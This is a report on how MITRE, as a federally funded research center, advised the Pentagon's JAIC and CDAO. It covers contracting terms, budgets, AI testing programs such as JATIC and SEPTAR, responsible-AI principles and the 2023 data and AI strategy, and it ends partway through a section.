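# MITRE's support to the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and Chief Digital and AI Office

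## How MITRE came to advise the Pentagon's AI office, and on what terms

The MITRE Corporation is a not-for-profit company that runs research and engineering centers for the United States government. One of them, the National Security Engineering Center (NSEC), works for the Defense Department, including the department's central office for artificial intelligence. The office opened in 2018 as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), became part of the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) in 2022, and took the name Super Intelligence Office in the autumn of 2026. MITRE's position is somewhere between an ordinary contractor and a part of the government, and the terms of that position explain much about what it can do for the office and why outsiders find the work hard to see.

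### The company and the office

MITRE began in 1958 as an adviser to military and civilian agencies on systems engineering, which means getting the parts of a large technical system to work together. Its early work included the nation's first air defense system. Today it runs six of the government's 42 research centers of this type, according to MITRE (2026). One of the six, NSEC, belongs to the Defense Department. MITRE's *R&D Centers* page lists the other five and their sponsors, which are civilian agencies in fields such as aviation, tax and health. The AI office is one of many NSEC customers, which by MITRE's description include every military branch and combatant command, the intelligence agencies, and the offices around the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

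The JAIC's job was to move AI from the laboratory into use across the armed forces. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which had just taken over the JAIC from the department's chief information officer, described the plan in its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). The JAIC would pick some pressing problems and build prototypes with commercial and academic partners. It would then use the prototypes to develop procedures for data, testing and cybersecurity that other parts of the department could reuse. Early projects dealt with maintenance and supply, disaster mapping and cyber defense. When the department folded the JAIC into the CDAO in 2022, the new office took charge of data and analytics as well as AI.

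In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and job titles, and the CDAO took its latest name, the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, pointed out that the new term changes no existing regulation and marks no technical milestone. Cameron Stanley, who oversees the office, announced that its programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted under the new banner." In Vincent's account of that assurance, he named no particular partner.

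The complaints were about information that disappeared when the office changed its name. The office's redesigned website lists two officials, Stanley and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes, and no longer discloses any other positions. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm to Vincent who runs the Maven Smart System, the department's flagship AI platform for command and intelligence. Savan Kong, once the department's chief experience officer, said that openness about leadership builds trust during a transition and that removing the information erodes it. The website also no longer shows the office's branches, which makes it harder to trace an outside adviser's role there.

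### What kind of body NSEC is

NSEC is a federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC. The government's purchasing rules define the term in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. An FFRDC meets a special long-term research or development need that an agency's own staff and existing contractors can't meet as effectively. A university, nonprofit organization or industrial firm runs the center, and the government pays for it.

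Unlike an ordinary contractor, the center gets access to government data, employees and facilities, and to other suppliers' data, including sensitive or proprietary data. In exchange, it must act in the public interest, disclose its affairs fully to the sponsoring agency and stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning interests elsewhere in the organization that could bias its judgment. This arrangement suits an AI office because somebody who compares two companies' models may need confidential data from both, and a third company with a model to sell would be a poor choice for the job.

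The center also may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms. The long-standing wording describes such competition only as "not the Government's intent." The overhaul text in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025) replaces that phrase with "must not."

The boundary between FFRDC work and government work is less clear. The Department of Defense's *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018), the instruction that governs all its centers, bars officials from using FFRDC personnel in place of government employees or support contractors. It also bars FFRDC personnel from performing "inherently governmental" functions, which only officials may carry out. But it permits work closely associated with those functions, such as policy development, acquisition planning and help with choosing among bidders,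 so long as officials oversee it. An NSEC engineer could therefore help write the criteria for buying an AI system, and so have considerable influence on the outcome, though an official would have to make the choice.

### How a piece of work gets set

The top layer is a sponsoring agreement. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Sponsoring agreements* section limits it to five years at a time, renewable after review. The agreement must include, among other things, a statement of the center's purpose and mission and a ban on competing with other organizations for federal work, except to run an FFRDC. The center may still answer an agency's request for information unless its sponsor objects. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering signs NSEC's agreement for the government as its "primary sponsor." The AI office is one level below, as what the Department of Defense calls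 a "work sponsor," an office that brings a task and the money for it.

The department manages NSEC through two contracts under the agreement, one awarded by the Air Force and one by the Army, according to *Federal Research Centers* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. All the department's FFRDC contracts are cost-type, so the government pays the center's allowable costs instead of a fixed price for a product.

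Congress also typically caps the amount of FFRDC work the department can use each year, which is measured in staff-years of technical effort (STE), each nominally 1,810 paid hours. For fiscal 2021 the cap was 6,053, according to GAO. Congress directed 1,148 of those to the five centers that do studies and analysis, which left 4,905 for the other five, including NSEC. Staff-years funded from intelligence budgets don't count toward the cap. The research and engineering office divides the total among the primary sponsors and sets a funding limit for each share. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* page describes sponsors' yearly requests as far above the cap, so an office with enough money may still not get the staff-years it wants, because it has to compete with other offices for them.

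To start a task, the work sponsor writes a project description with the requirements, approach, schedule and deliverables, and must justify using an FFRDC over the alternatives. The Department of Defense lets FFRDC staff join discussions while the description is being drafted, so the adviser can influence its own assignment. The primary sponsor must then approve the work before it goes on contract. During the task, a government monitor follows progress, and the work sponsor reports back on performance and the value of the results. The results go to the Defense Technical Information Center, the department's document archive, unless they are Top Secret or fall into certain other classified categories. Depositing a report there does not publish it, and every sponsoring agreement must describe a process for review before publication.

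MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DoW Project Sponsor Guide* (2026) explains the contracting procedure at a sister center with the same primary sponsor as NSEC. ("DoW" is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, which only Congress can formally rename.) The customer and the laboratory agree on a detailed statement of work, which is not binding and which they can revise as the research progresses. The contract contains only a broader technical summary, and no work may begin until the contracting officer has put the project on contract. MITRE's procedure may well differ in its details, but if NSEC's contracts are similar, the contract file would give only a rough idea of what the engineers do from month to month.

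### A vacancy on the CDAO project

MITRE's 2024 job advertisement *Deputy Project Lead, CDAO Project* gives the clearest view of how this works for the AI office, which it misnames the "Chief Data and Artificial Intelligence Office." The duties it lists follow the process fairly closely. The deputy would work with CDAO leaders to shape MITRE's work program for the office, and with task leaders to approve work plans, resolve issues and avoid duplication. The deputy would also "justify NSEC ceiling allocations," meaning argue for the project's share of the rationed staff-years.

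The successful candidate needed a Top Secret clearance and had to work at the customer's site in Falls Church, Virginia, or at the Pentagon at least once a week. Experience with AI assurance (building a reasoned case that a system will do what it should), AI testing and strategic planning for the department was an advantage. These preferences suggest what the project dealt with, but they don't establish its actual tasks.

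The advertisement's preferred qualifications include experience leading large teams of "8 STE or larger," roughly eight people working full time. The figure refers to teams the candidate has already led. The advertisement does not give the size of the CDAO team, which may have been bigger or smaller.

Two of the deputy's duties were in tension. The deputy was to learn the customer's mission and fit MITRE's tasks to it, but also to align the project with MITRE's corporate strategy and advocate for MITRE's work with the sponsor. These duties would be familiar at most consulting firms, but they are a little awkward for an adviser that promotes itself as having nothing to sell.

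### What the budget can and cannot reveal

Budget documents for the JAIC years show almost nothing about how much the office paid MITRE. The cost table in the Defense Information Systems Agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2022 Budget Estimates* (2021) lists the JAIC's research money as a single line for product development, with $183.8 million for fiscal 2020 and $137.1 million for 2021. The column for the organization performing the work reads "TBD," to be determined. The agency's 2019 exhibit has the same entry for the original 2020 request of $208.8 million. The 2019 text lists FFRDCs as a type of partner, along with technology companies, consulting firms and universities, but names no specific organizations.

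The same book is much more detailed about the Global Command and Control System, software that gives commanders a shared picture of the battlefield, which appears a few pages after the JAIC's tables. Its costs run over several pages, with separate headings for development, support, testing and management services, and many of the lines name a company or a government office. One line lists MITRE at $0.6 million for management services in fiscal 2021, in a program of $75.8 million, so such a payment can be less than one percent of a program. The format allows for naming an FFRDC, so the blank in the JAIC's table reflects how that table was filled in and is not evidence that MITRE was absent.

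The JAIC's request in its existing budget category fell by $127.0 million in 2022, to $10.0 million, mostly because $106.4 million moved to a new category for software programs. The JAIC requested $186.6 million in the new category, including $72.7 million that had previously come from the operations and maintenance budget. Without that $72.7 million, the 2022 request across both categories comes to about $124 million, a modest drop from $137.1 million the year before. The performer in the new category is again listed as "TBD."

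The Defense Information Systems Agency linked the transferred money to buying "highly technical expertise" in program management, data management and AI test and evaluation, among other things. Advice from an FFRDC would fit that description better than it fits product development. If MITRE's fees came out of operations money, the research tables for 2020 and 2021 would have omitted them even if the agency had filled in the tables carefully. This is an inference from the document's wording, and the document does not name the recipients.

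The payment method also makes the work harder to trace. Under the instruction, a defense office that puts work on an FFRDC contract managed by another part of the department sends the money through an interdepartmental purchase request. A task for the CDAO would therefore be on one of NSEC's Air Force or Army contracts, and a search for awards under the CDAO's name could miss it.

### The argument over FFRDC advisers

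The first argument for using a center like NSEC is continuity. MITRE (2025) promotes itself as offering long-term institutional memory, technical depth and freedom from commercial conflicts of interest. The claim about memory has some force here, because the AI office has changed its name twice in eight years, and an anonymous source suggested to Vincent that several senior posts were empty in November 2026. An outside team that stayed through such changes could know things about the office's earlier decisions that its new leaders did not. Access is a second advantage, for the reason already given. A third is that such a center has no product to sell, while most people who understand AI well work for someone selling it.

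The oldest objection is that the department has historically awarded its FFRDC contracts without competitive bidding. Industry representatives have complained that other organizations could provide similar support. In the 1990s a Department of Defense task force concluded that the department still needed FFRDCs but should confine them to work that requires their special attributes and buy the rest competitively.

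GAO found that every primary sponsor had examined other possible sources before awarding a contract, but those reviews may not have been thorough. For NSEC, the primary sponsor surveyed major stakeholders, asked them about alternatives and why these were not feasible, and concluded that MITRE had expertise not available elsewhere. Stakeholders who already relied on MITRE would have been knowledgeable but not very neutral.

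The Center for Naval Analyses, another FFRDC, faced a stiffer test. Its sponsor hired an outside firm, which found 1,645 potential alternatives and narrowed them to 21. All 21 could supply the skills in their own fields, but the center kept its work because no other candidate had all the skills in one organization. That is a decent argument for keeping a center but a weaker one for giving it any particular task, since a single task, such as writing a test plan for one AI system, may need only one of those skills. The requirement that work sponsors justify each project is meant to catch such cases, and the system depends heavily on sponsors taking it seriously.

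MITRE also has a financial interest in the advice it gives. It has no shareholders and sells no AI products, but it has a payroll to meet, and its revenue in fiscal 2021 was $2.1 billion. An organization that helps a customer decide what it needs, and then supplies some of it, has a reason to find more needs. The best answer to this concern is the cap on staff-years. MITRE cannot expand its defense work just by persuading offices to ask for more, and because requests already exceed the cap, it has little need to seek more work. But the cap applies only to the total, so each project team still has a reason to argue for its own share. The 2024 advertisement included this in the deputy's duties.

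Secrecy seems the hardest objection to answer. Even the Pentagon office that oversees all the FFRDCs told GAO that it had met resistance when it asked for project-level spending data. It also had no guaranteed access to yearly performance information outside a review that may come only every five years. GAO recommended that the department require such information annually, and the department agreed. NSEC's position is somewhat better than most because its primary sponsor is inside the overseeing office, though GAO counted all ten centers as affected. None of this gives the public a list of projects. Some of the secrecy is justified, since the work can involve classified systems and companies' confidential data, but publishing the total number of staff-years spent on the AI office would reveal neither.

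### Reading the evidence

Only a source that names MITRE's work for the JAIC or the CDAO shows that MITRE supported either office. The 2024 advertisement does so for the CDAO. It establishes that a project existed and that MITRE was staffing it, though not what the project delivered. The entry for the command and control system links MITRE to a different defense program, and NSEC has so many customers that work for one is no sign of work for another. The JAIC's cost tables describe the office's spending and do not mention MITRE. A strategy or software tool that the office issued under its own name is not evidence of MITRE's support either, and a person's move from MITRE to the JAIC, such as Jonathan Elliott's, does not make the JAIC's later work MITRE's.

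## Testing and assuring military AI

Testing is the best-documented part of MITRE's support to the Pentagon's AI office. A learned model is harder to test than ordinary software, which testers can check against the rules its programmers wrote. Developers instead train a learned model by showing it many examples and correcting its mistakes. This produces numerical parameters, perhaps hundreds of millions of them in a model that interprets images, which have no plain meaning that a tester could check.

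### Why the usual methods fall short

Testers can't try an aircraft or a gun under every condition, so they try a few well-chosen ones and assume that performance changes smoothly in between. Physics mostly supports this assumption, and testers can also use physics to predict where it fails, for instance near the speed of sound. Most learned models have no such theory, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and a very small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. A model may therefore pass tests under two conditions and still fail under a condition between them. The department recommends that testers measure average and worst-case performance separately and search for inputs that break the model.

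A model's behavior also depends on the data it learned from. A model trained and tested on unrealistic images can score well and still fail in the field. Test results may also no longer hold after developers retrain the model or conditions drift from those in the training data. The CDAO's briefing slides *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* warn about dividing data between training and testing: "you will almost certainly get it wrong the first time." The office advises programs to keep some data in reserve.

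### From the model to the mission

In May 2024 the CDAO (2024) announced frameworks for four kinds of testing. Model testing examines the model and its data by themselves. Systems integration testing checks whether the model still works, securely and reliably, after engineers build it into a larger system. Human-systems testing examines the users, including their workload and whether they trust the system as much as its performance deserves. Operational testing tries the system and its users together in realistic missions.

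An example with invented figures shows why a program needs all four. Suppose a model looks for military vehicles in drone images. Testers give it 100 clear images and 100 blurred ones, each with one vehicle. The model finds 90 vehicles in the clear set and 60 in the blurred set, so blur raises the miss rate from 10 to 40 percent. With so few images, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83 to 94 percent for clear images and from 50 to 69 percent for blurred ones, but the gap is too wide to be chance. This is a solid finding about the model, and its developers might collect more blurred images for training.

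It is much less informative about the mission. The expected detection rate is 0.9 − 0.3*b*, where *b* is the share of mission images that are blurry. That is 84 percent if a fifth of the images are blurry and 66 percent if four-fifths are, but the test does not provide a value for *b*. The figures also leave out false alarms, so a model could find most of the vehicles while also flagging every rock. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a similar hypothetical case, in which developers focus so much on avoiding misses when they train a chemical-attack detector that its false alarms make it unusable.

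A drone would normally photograph the same vehicle several times. If the misses were independent, three blurred images would give a 94 percent chance of at least one detection. But one shaking camera may spoil all three, and then the chance could be as low as 60 percent. Testers would need to fly the drone, camera and model together to find out. They would also need to watch real operators, who might check the blurry images themselves or assume there was no vehicle because the model reported none. Even then, only a realistic exercise would show whether the warnings came in time to be useful against an enemy hiding its vehicles.

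### What MITRE did for the JAIC

By May 2020 the JAIC had its own test team, led by Jane Pinelis. According to the JAIC, the team worked on algorithm, system and operational testing for every AI product. It had also bought a "test harness" for a logistics project. This software runs vendors' models on representative data and measures their accuracy. The JAIC mentioned partners in government, industry and universities but did not name MITRE. Pinelis said the office was trying to hire more people with AI and testing skills.

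The evidence of MITRE's part in this work comes mainly from the career of one engineer, Jonathan Elliott. *Jonathan Elliott Appointed JAIC Chief of Test & Evaluation* (Hoffman, 2022) reported that Elliott had led MITRE's AI and engineering support to the JAIC before he took the government job that May. According to a speaker biography published by the National Defense Industrial Association, he also led the FFRDC's efforts to develop AI assurance methods and had worked to set up the JAIC since 2019. These two short accounts are good evidence that MITRE supported the JAIC and worked on assurance, but neither names a report, tool or test that MITRE delivered.

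AI assurance is broader than testing. MITRE (2024) defines it as a process for discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout a system's life. The CDAO says it aims to give commanders, buyers and others "justified confidence" in a system. In the vehicle example, an assurance case would combine the model's scores with results from test flights and trials with operators, and perhaps a rule against relying on the detector in heavy blur. MITRE published its definition two years after Elliott left, in a paper about AI across government, so it indicates the company's general approach but doesn't record what the JAIC received.

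NDIA's biography also credits Elliott with helping to design the AI testing framework then in use at the JAIC. If he did this as a MITRE employee, it would be MITRE's most important known contribution. But the biography does not make clear who employed him at the time, and it mentions the work right after describing his earlier job as a chief engineer at the Test Resource Management Center, a government organization.

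The earliest evidence found of MITRE's work at the JAIC dates from 2019. Elliott had spent nearly three years at MITRE when he left, so he must have joined around the middle of that year, and his career can't show what the company did before then. No source has been found for any MITRE work at the JAIC in 2018, the year the center opened. The record is also thin for later years, so this is weak evidence that MITRE did no work there in 2018.

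Elliott's move probably made the JAIC a better customer, because officials are supposed to oversee FFRDC work and can't do that well if none of them understands it. Few people know both military testing and machine learning, and a list of problems in the CDAO's slides begins with the lack of such knowledge among the department's own testers. Before he joined MITRE, Elliott had been a Navy test engineer and had overseen the development of test technology.

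The JAIC's testing lost some independence from MITRE in May 2022, when Elliott, who had recently led the MITRE team supporting the office, took charge of it. He would naturally have found methods he had helped to develop convincing, and he knew whom to call at MITRE for more help. MITRE had no product to sell, but that did not prevent this kind of familiarity. No source suggests that Elliott steered work to MITRE.

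### JATIC and its tools

Military programs had been building their own test software, with little assurance that one program's tools would work with another's. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes the result as fragmented. The CDAO's slides quote a study of the same problem that found widespread interest in shared infrastructure for testing AI. The office responded with the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of software libraries with common formats for models, data and measurements. It also offered a ready-made platform, RAVEN, for teams that had nowhere to run the libraries.

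The CDAO confined JATIC to model testing. A tool for testing models can serve many missions, while the later stages require knowledge of each system. The program started with computer vision models that classify images or detect objects in them. In the example above, JATIC could help produce the figures of 90 and 60, but it was not meant for the questions that came after.

Two of the tools come from Kitware, a software company. Its Natural Robustness Toolkit alters images to imitate the effects of real sensors, so testers could study blur without waiting for bad flying conditions. Its Explainable AI Toolkit marks the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. An analyst could use it to check whether a detector was responding to the vehicle or to the road beneath it. Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract to continue work on both. The CDAO's slides list these developers:

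| Developer | JATIC tools | Use |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Attacks on models, and defenses |
| Two Six Technologies | Armory | Large-scale tests of attacks and defenses |
| ARiA | Dataset analysis library | Measuring similarity, drift and complexity in data |
| Kitware | Explainable AI and Natural Robustness toolkits | Explaining outputs; imitating sensor effects |
| MIT | jatic toolbox and rAI Toolbox | Common software formats; altering data to test robustness |
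| Quansight | Nebari | A shared platform for data science |
| MORSE Corp | Terminus, RealLabel and Gradient | Splitting data, finding label errors and writing reports |

MITRE is not on the list, and the similarly named MIT is a separate institution. Several of the tools existed as open-source software before the CDAO brought them into the program. By June 2024 Elliott was presenting JATIC on the CDAO's behalf in a conference paper written with Asif Mehmood. The paper, *Overview of the CDAO JATIC program* (Elliot and Mehmood, 2024), spells Elliott's name with one "t."

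MITRE's *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) Joint AI Test Infrastructure* (2023), an October notice for student projects, shows the company's connection to JATIC. MITRE invited teams of two to four graduate students to use the JATIC tools or evaluate them for qualities such as usability and fit with other software. Students could bring their own vision models, did not need a security clearance and could not expect funding. Their contact was a MITRE employee.

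The notice shows that MITRE wanted outside users to try the tools and was ready to deal with those users. It does not mention MITRE building any of the tools or indicate whether a student team took up the offer. MITRE's access to the tools does not imply a special role, because the CDAO let anyone with an FFRDC email address register for them.

### SEPTAR and the work of another institute

MITRE's fullest public account of how to test AI is SEPTAR, short for "Systems Engineering Processes to Test AI Right." A MITRE team produced it while supporting a different sponsor, the Pentagon's office for Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments (DTE&A), which deals with testing during a system's development. DTE&A belongs to the research and engineering organization whose head signs NSEC's sponsoring agreement.

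MITRE's *DTE&A Systems Engineering Processes to Test AI Right* (2023) describes testing an AI system from before its purchase through retraining. Testers first help write requirements based on real missions. The contract then secures the data and documents they will need. During development, the team tests the model as a separate part and records its data, limits and results on standard "cards." The system then goes through formal developmental and operational tests. After fielding, the team monitors the system, collects users' complaints and retrains the model when necessary. In one of MITRE's cases, tank recognition, scoring is easy because testers know the right answers, but covering the variety of cameras and other sensors is harder.

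The CDAO was one of about a dozen organizations that contributed to SEPTAR, and MITRE recommended the CDAO's procedures for the formal testing stage. These links show that the CDAO influenced MITRE's document, but they are not evidence that MITRE wrote it for the CDAO. DTE&A wanted four or five programs to try the process free of charge. In September 2023 it was still looking for projects, and no published results have been found.

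DTE&A's February 2025 guidebook, quoted earlier on why learned models are hard to test, lists SEPTAR among its references. Both documents recommend involving testers early, contracting for data and using cards. These ideas were already common, though, and for the cards the guidebook refers readers to a 2019 paper by Mitchell and colleagues and a Google website. The overlap is therefore too general to show how much the guidebook drew on SEPTAR. It draws more openly on the CDAO, whose four frameworks have their own section.

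Jordan and Sparrow, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, another operator of FFRDCs, presented the guidebook to testers in June 2025 in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). They went through its contents, including the section on the CDAO frameworks, and gave a contact address at the institute for people who wanted to help with later editions. On the public record, at least, the institute is closer to the guidebook than MITRE is. MITRE staff had, however, joined the same two presenters that April for a DAU webinar, *DTE&A's Guidance and Tools For Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Systems* (2025). The CDAO's slides do not identify who wrote its study of gaps in test infrastructure, and nothing found connects the study to MITRE.

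### Buying tests from companies

The JAIC also arranged for offices to buy testing commercially. In early 2022 the Army's contracting command, acting for the JAIC, awarded 79 vendors blanket purchase agreements, which set terms in advance so that offices can order quickly. The JAIC said that 44 of the vendors were small businesses and 35 were large, but it did not name them. The consulting firm LMI announced in *LMI Awarded JAIC Artificial Intelligence Center BPA for Test & Evaluation* (Tischler, 2022) that it was one of them, and gave a ceiling of $249 million over five years. Noblis (2022) announced that it was a prime contractor, with two smaller companies on its team.

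The ceiling limits orders, and actual spending may be far lower. HigherGov, a website that compiles contract data, shows 0 percent of the ceiling used on its page for one vendor, Scale AI. Such compilations can miss orders, so the figure is only weak evidence that few orders were placed.

The CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services* advertises services ranging from algorithm testing to trials with users, with orders taking less than 90 days. An office could hire Noblis to run the blurred-image test and ask MITRE whether blur was the right problem to test for, but in practice the two roles overlap because the advertised services also include test planning and reporting, which an adviser might do as well.

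Noblis describes itself much as MITRE does, as an independent nonprofit that does objective work. This lends some support to the old industry complaint that other organizations could do what FFRDCs do. But Scale AI sells AI products and training data, so an office that wanted a neutral judge would have to check each vendor's other business, while an FFRDC has already been checked by its sponsor.

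### Testing work in 2025 and 2026

MITRE was still helping DTE&A with AI in September 2025. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) argued for treating testing as a process that starts with the system's life cycle, not as a single event. According to a Department of Defense web page archived in May 2026, DTE&A had no formally approved policy on testing AI and was referring testers to the guidebook in the meantime. Jordan and Sparrow had announced a second edition that would cover generative AI, which the first edition mostly left for later.

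There is less evidence about the AI office. In July 2026 the CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page still listed JATIC and all four frameworks, but no source found mentions JATIC under the office's new name or shows whether MITRE still helps with testing there. The commercial agreements are near their end. HigherGov gives January 27, 2027, as the last day for orders under Scale AI's agreement, after a one-year extension, and Noblis (2023) says its own runs until February 2027. No announcement of a replacement was found.

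## Responsible AI and the 2023 adoption strategy

The Pentagon set out what it requires of AI systems in a series of responsible-AI documents between 2020 and 2023, and in a strategy for data, analytics and AI in November 2023. The JAIC and then the CDAO led the work on both. MITRE was supporting the JAIC from about 2019 and the CDAO by 2024, so it may well have contributed to these policies, but the official accounts of them do not mention the company.

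### The five principles

According to *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024), the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and made the JAIC responsible for coordinating and implementing them. The table paraphrases each principle and applies it to the invented vehicle detector from the section on testing.

| Principle | What the department promises | What it could mean for the detector |
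|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI | A named officer answers for how the unit uses it |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias | Developers check whether it misses more vehicles in forest than in desert |
| Traceable | The relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data and design | Developers keep records of the training images |
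| Reliable | Each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for them throughout its life | Testers repeat the trials after retraining |
| Governable | The system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can shut it off | Operators can disable it when it misbehaves |

CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)* traces the principles to rules the military already had, including the Constitution, the law of war and existing treaties. The principles apply to office software as well as weapons, and they are very general. For instance, staff must have an "appropriate" understanding of a system, and a program manager could read that word almost any way.

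### From principles to a project team

The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which the Deputy Secretary of Defense signed in June 2022, was meant to fix this. It divided the work into 64 "lines of effort," which teams across the department own and the CDAO's responsible-AI division coordinates. Brooks, in *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit*, lists the six aims behind them: continuous oversight, users' trust, control of risk throughout a system's life, requirements that match real operational needs, cooperation at home and abroad, and a trained workforce. The Pathway is therefore mostly a plan for the institution, though it also required the department to build tools, which a team fielding an AI system would need more than the plan itself.

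The CDAO released the Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. It is a website with assessment questions and a database of more than 70 tools, most of them existing open-source software. The questions follow a project through seven stages: intake, ideation, assessment, acquisition or development, testing, deployment, and use. According to CDAO's *Executive Summary*, at intake the team reviews lessons from earlier projects, finds the relevant laws and policies, consults the people affected, and defines the use in concrete terms before it decides whether to go on.

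Some questions are labeled "gate," meaning the team should deal with them before moving to the next stage. Each item also lists who does the work, who gives final approval and whom the team should consult or inform. This is useful because a program manager is unlikely to be able to answer questions about both data law and model design.

Teams use a list of "Statements of Concern", which are short descriptions of a risk or an opportunity, throughout the process. The CDAO asks them to estimate the impact and likelihood of each one, rank it, propose measures to reduce the risk and decide how to tell whether those measures work. The CDAO's *Examples of Statements of Concern* includes the risk that a project will accidentally disclose sensitive data about people. It suggests using software to monitor the risk of re-identification, and its remedies include removing identifying details, limiting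 access and encrypting the data.

### "Governable," step by step

Under the fifth principle, a system should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people should be able to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. For the first of these, the CDAO gives the example of a project that detects and tracks objects. The office points the team to tools for "competence estimation," which help determine whether the system is fit to judge a particular case. Some estimate how uncertain the model's answer is, and others check whether an input differs too much from the training data.

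The invented detector found 90 vehicles in 100 clear images but only 60 in 100 blurred ones. Its team might record the concern that "the detector may miss vehicles in blurred images without warning the operator." To reduce the risk, the team adds software that flags unfamiliar images for an operator to inspect. Suppose the software flags 80 of the blurred images and 10 of the clear ones. Only 20 blurred images go unflagged, so at least 20 of the 40 missed vehicles, and possibly all 40, are in flagged images, where an operator could still find them. The team has to compare the flags with the misses to find out how many are. It also has to consider the extra work, since an operator would now inspect 90 of the 200 images by hand.

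The team would file the concern with its ratings, the test results, the threshold for flagging an image and the reasons for choosing that threshold. For deployment, CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* covers whether users understand the system's limits and errors, and whether they have a portal or other system for flagging concerns. Training records and a working reporting procedure would be suitable evidence. These records wouldn't show that people can turn the detector off, which is also part of the principle, so the team could add the results of a flight test in which an operator disables the detector and continues with the ordinary camera picture.

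The CDAO lets each project set its own pass mark because it believes the teams have the expertise to decide what is appropriate. A single mark would probably not suit both a chemical-attack detector and a program that predicts demand for spare parts. But a team under pressure to deliver could answer every question honestly and still set a low mark. The CDAO planned to add benchmarks for common models and uses in later versions.

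The Toolkit was also voluntary and had no legal or policy authority of its own. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, gave it some indirect force, because since 2023 the directive has required projects to show plans for following the principles and the Pathway. A weapons team could use its Toolkit records to help meet that requirement. For a logistics program, the main incentive was that the same records might help it get legal or security approval.

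### Who built the Toolkit

The Toolkit's public materials credit a government official as its author. The slides by Johnson and Hanna list Matthew Johnson, then the CDAO's acting chief of responsible AI, as its "Chief Architect." Drew Brooks, who presented the Toolkit elsewhere, was the department's lead scientist for responsible-AI tools.

CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* names three outside foundations for the toolkit: guidelines and worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology; the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency; and IEEE 7000, an engineering standard for dealing with ethical concerns during design. The summary adds "among other sources" but does not list them.

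MITRE does not appear in the CDAO's two background pages or in the two sets of slides. This is slight evidence against a MITRE framework being one of the Toolkit's main foundations, because the CDAO was willing to credit outside bodies for those. It is much weaker evidence about whether MITRE did any of the work. The CDAO drew on its own market research and on a survey of responsible-AI tools in fiscal 2022, and the slides do not identify who did either. An FFRDC would be a natural choice for such work, but so would a consulting firm or the office's own staff.

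It is also unclear who wrote the Pathway. Both presentations describe what the Deputy Secretary ordered but don't name the drafters. MITRE's 2024 job advertisement adds little evidence. It mentions leadership in military AI ethics and safety, but as part of the CDAO's mission, and the qualifications it lists for MITRE's deputy project leader include AI assurance and testing but not ethics or responsible AI. Assurance overlaps with responsible AI, so MITRE's team may well have worked on responsible AI through assurance.

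### Data before AI

The department's other major policy of 2023, the *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (Department of Defense, 2023), covered a much wider field. It replaced the 2018 AI strategy and the 2020 data strategy, combining the two subjects after the department had merged offices to create the CDAO. Demarest (2023) reported in *Pentagon debuts new data and AI strategy after Biden's executive order* that the Pentagon already had more than 685 AI projects by early 2021, so a central office could not have run them all.

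The strategy's central idea is a pyramid called the "AI Hierarchy of Needs," with good data at the bottom, analytics in the middle and responsible AI at the top. Craig Martell, who then led the CDAO, said in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Unveils New AI Adoption Strategy*, "If you do not have high-quality data, AI is a fool's errand." Data governance, meaning clear rules about who looks after data and who may use it, supports the two lower layers, while testing and assurance support the top one.

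Bad data can spoil the test as well as the model. Suppose 10 of the 100 clear drone images are labeled "vehicle" but show no vehicle. A perfect detector would score 90 percent, and testers might send it back to its developers to fix errors it didn't make.

The Department of Defense set six goals:

- better data management
- useful tools for both business and combat
- stronger governance with fewer policy barriers
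- shared but decentralized computing infrastructure
- partnerships with industry, universities and allies
- more skilled staff

The 2023 strategy called for each part of the department to treat its data as a product, with an owner answerable for quality and access. Owners would check, among other things, whether the data were accurate, complete, consistent and recent enough for the purpose. Offices should first adopt software the department already had, then look to buy it, and build their own only if neither option met their needs.

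Martell described the strategy's hierarchy, which puts data first, as a logical order rather than a timetable, so offices would not have to wait indefinitely for good enough data. In the strategy's example, a user who asks for an advanced decision model might get a simple dashboard in the meantime and learn from it what to ask for next. That is sensible, but it does not specify how good the data must be before an office relies on AI for something serious. The department let its components assess their own data maturity and promised performance measures later.

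### Drafting, advising and carrying out

The strategy has a foreword by Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, and no acknowledgments. The Department of the Air Force credits the CDAO with developing it. MITRE could still have been involved in any of three ways, each of which would need separate evidence.

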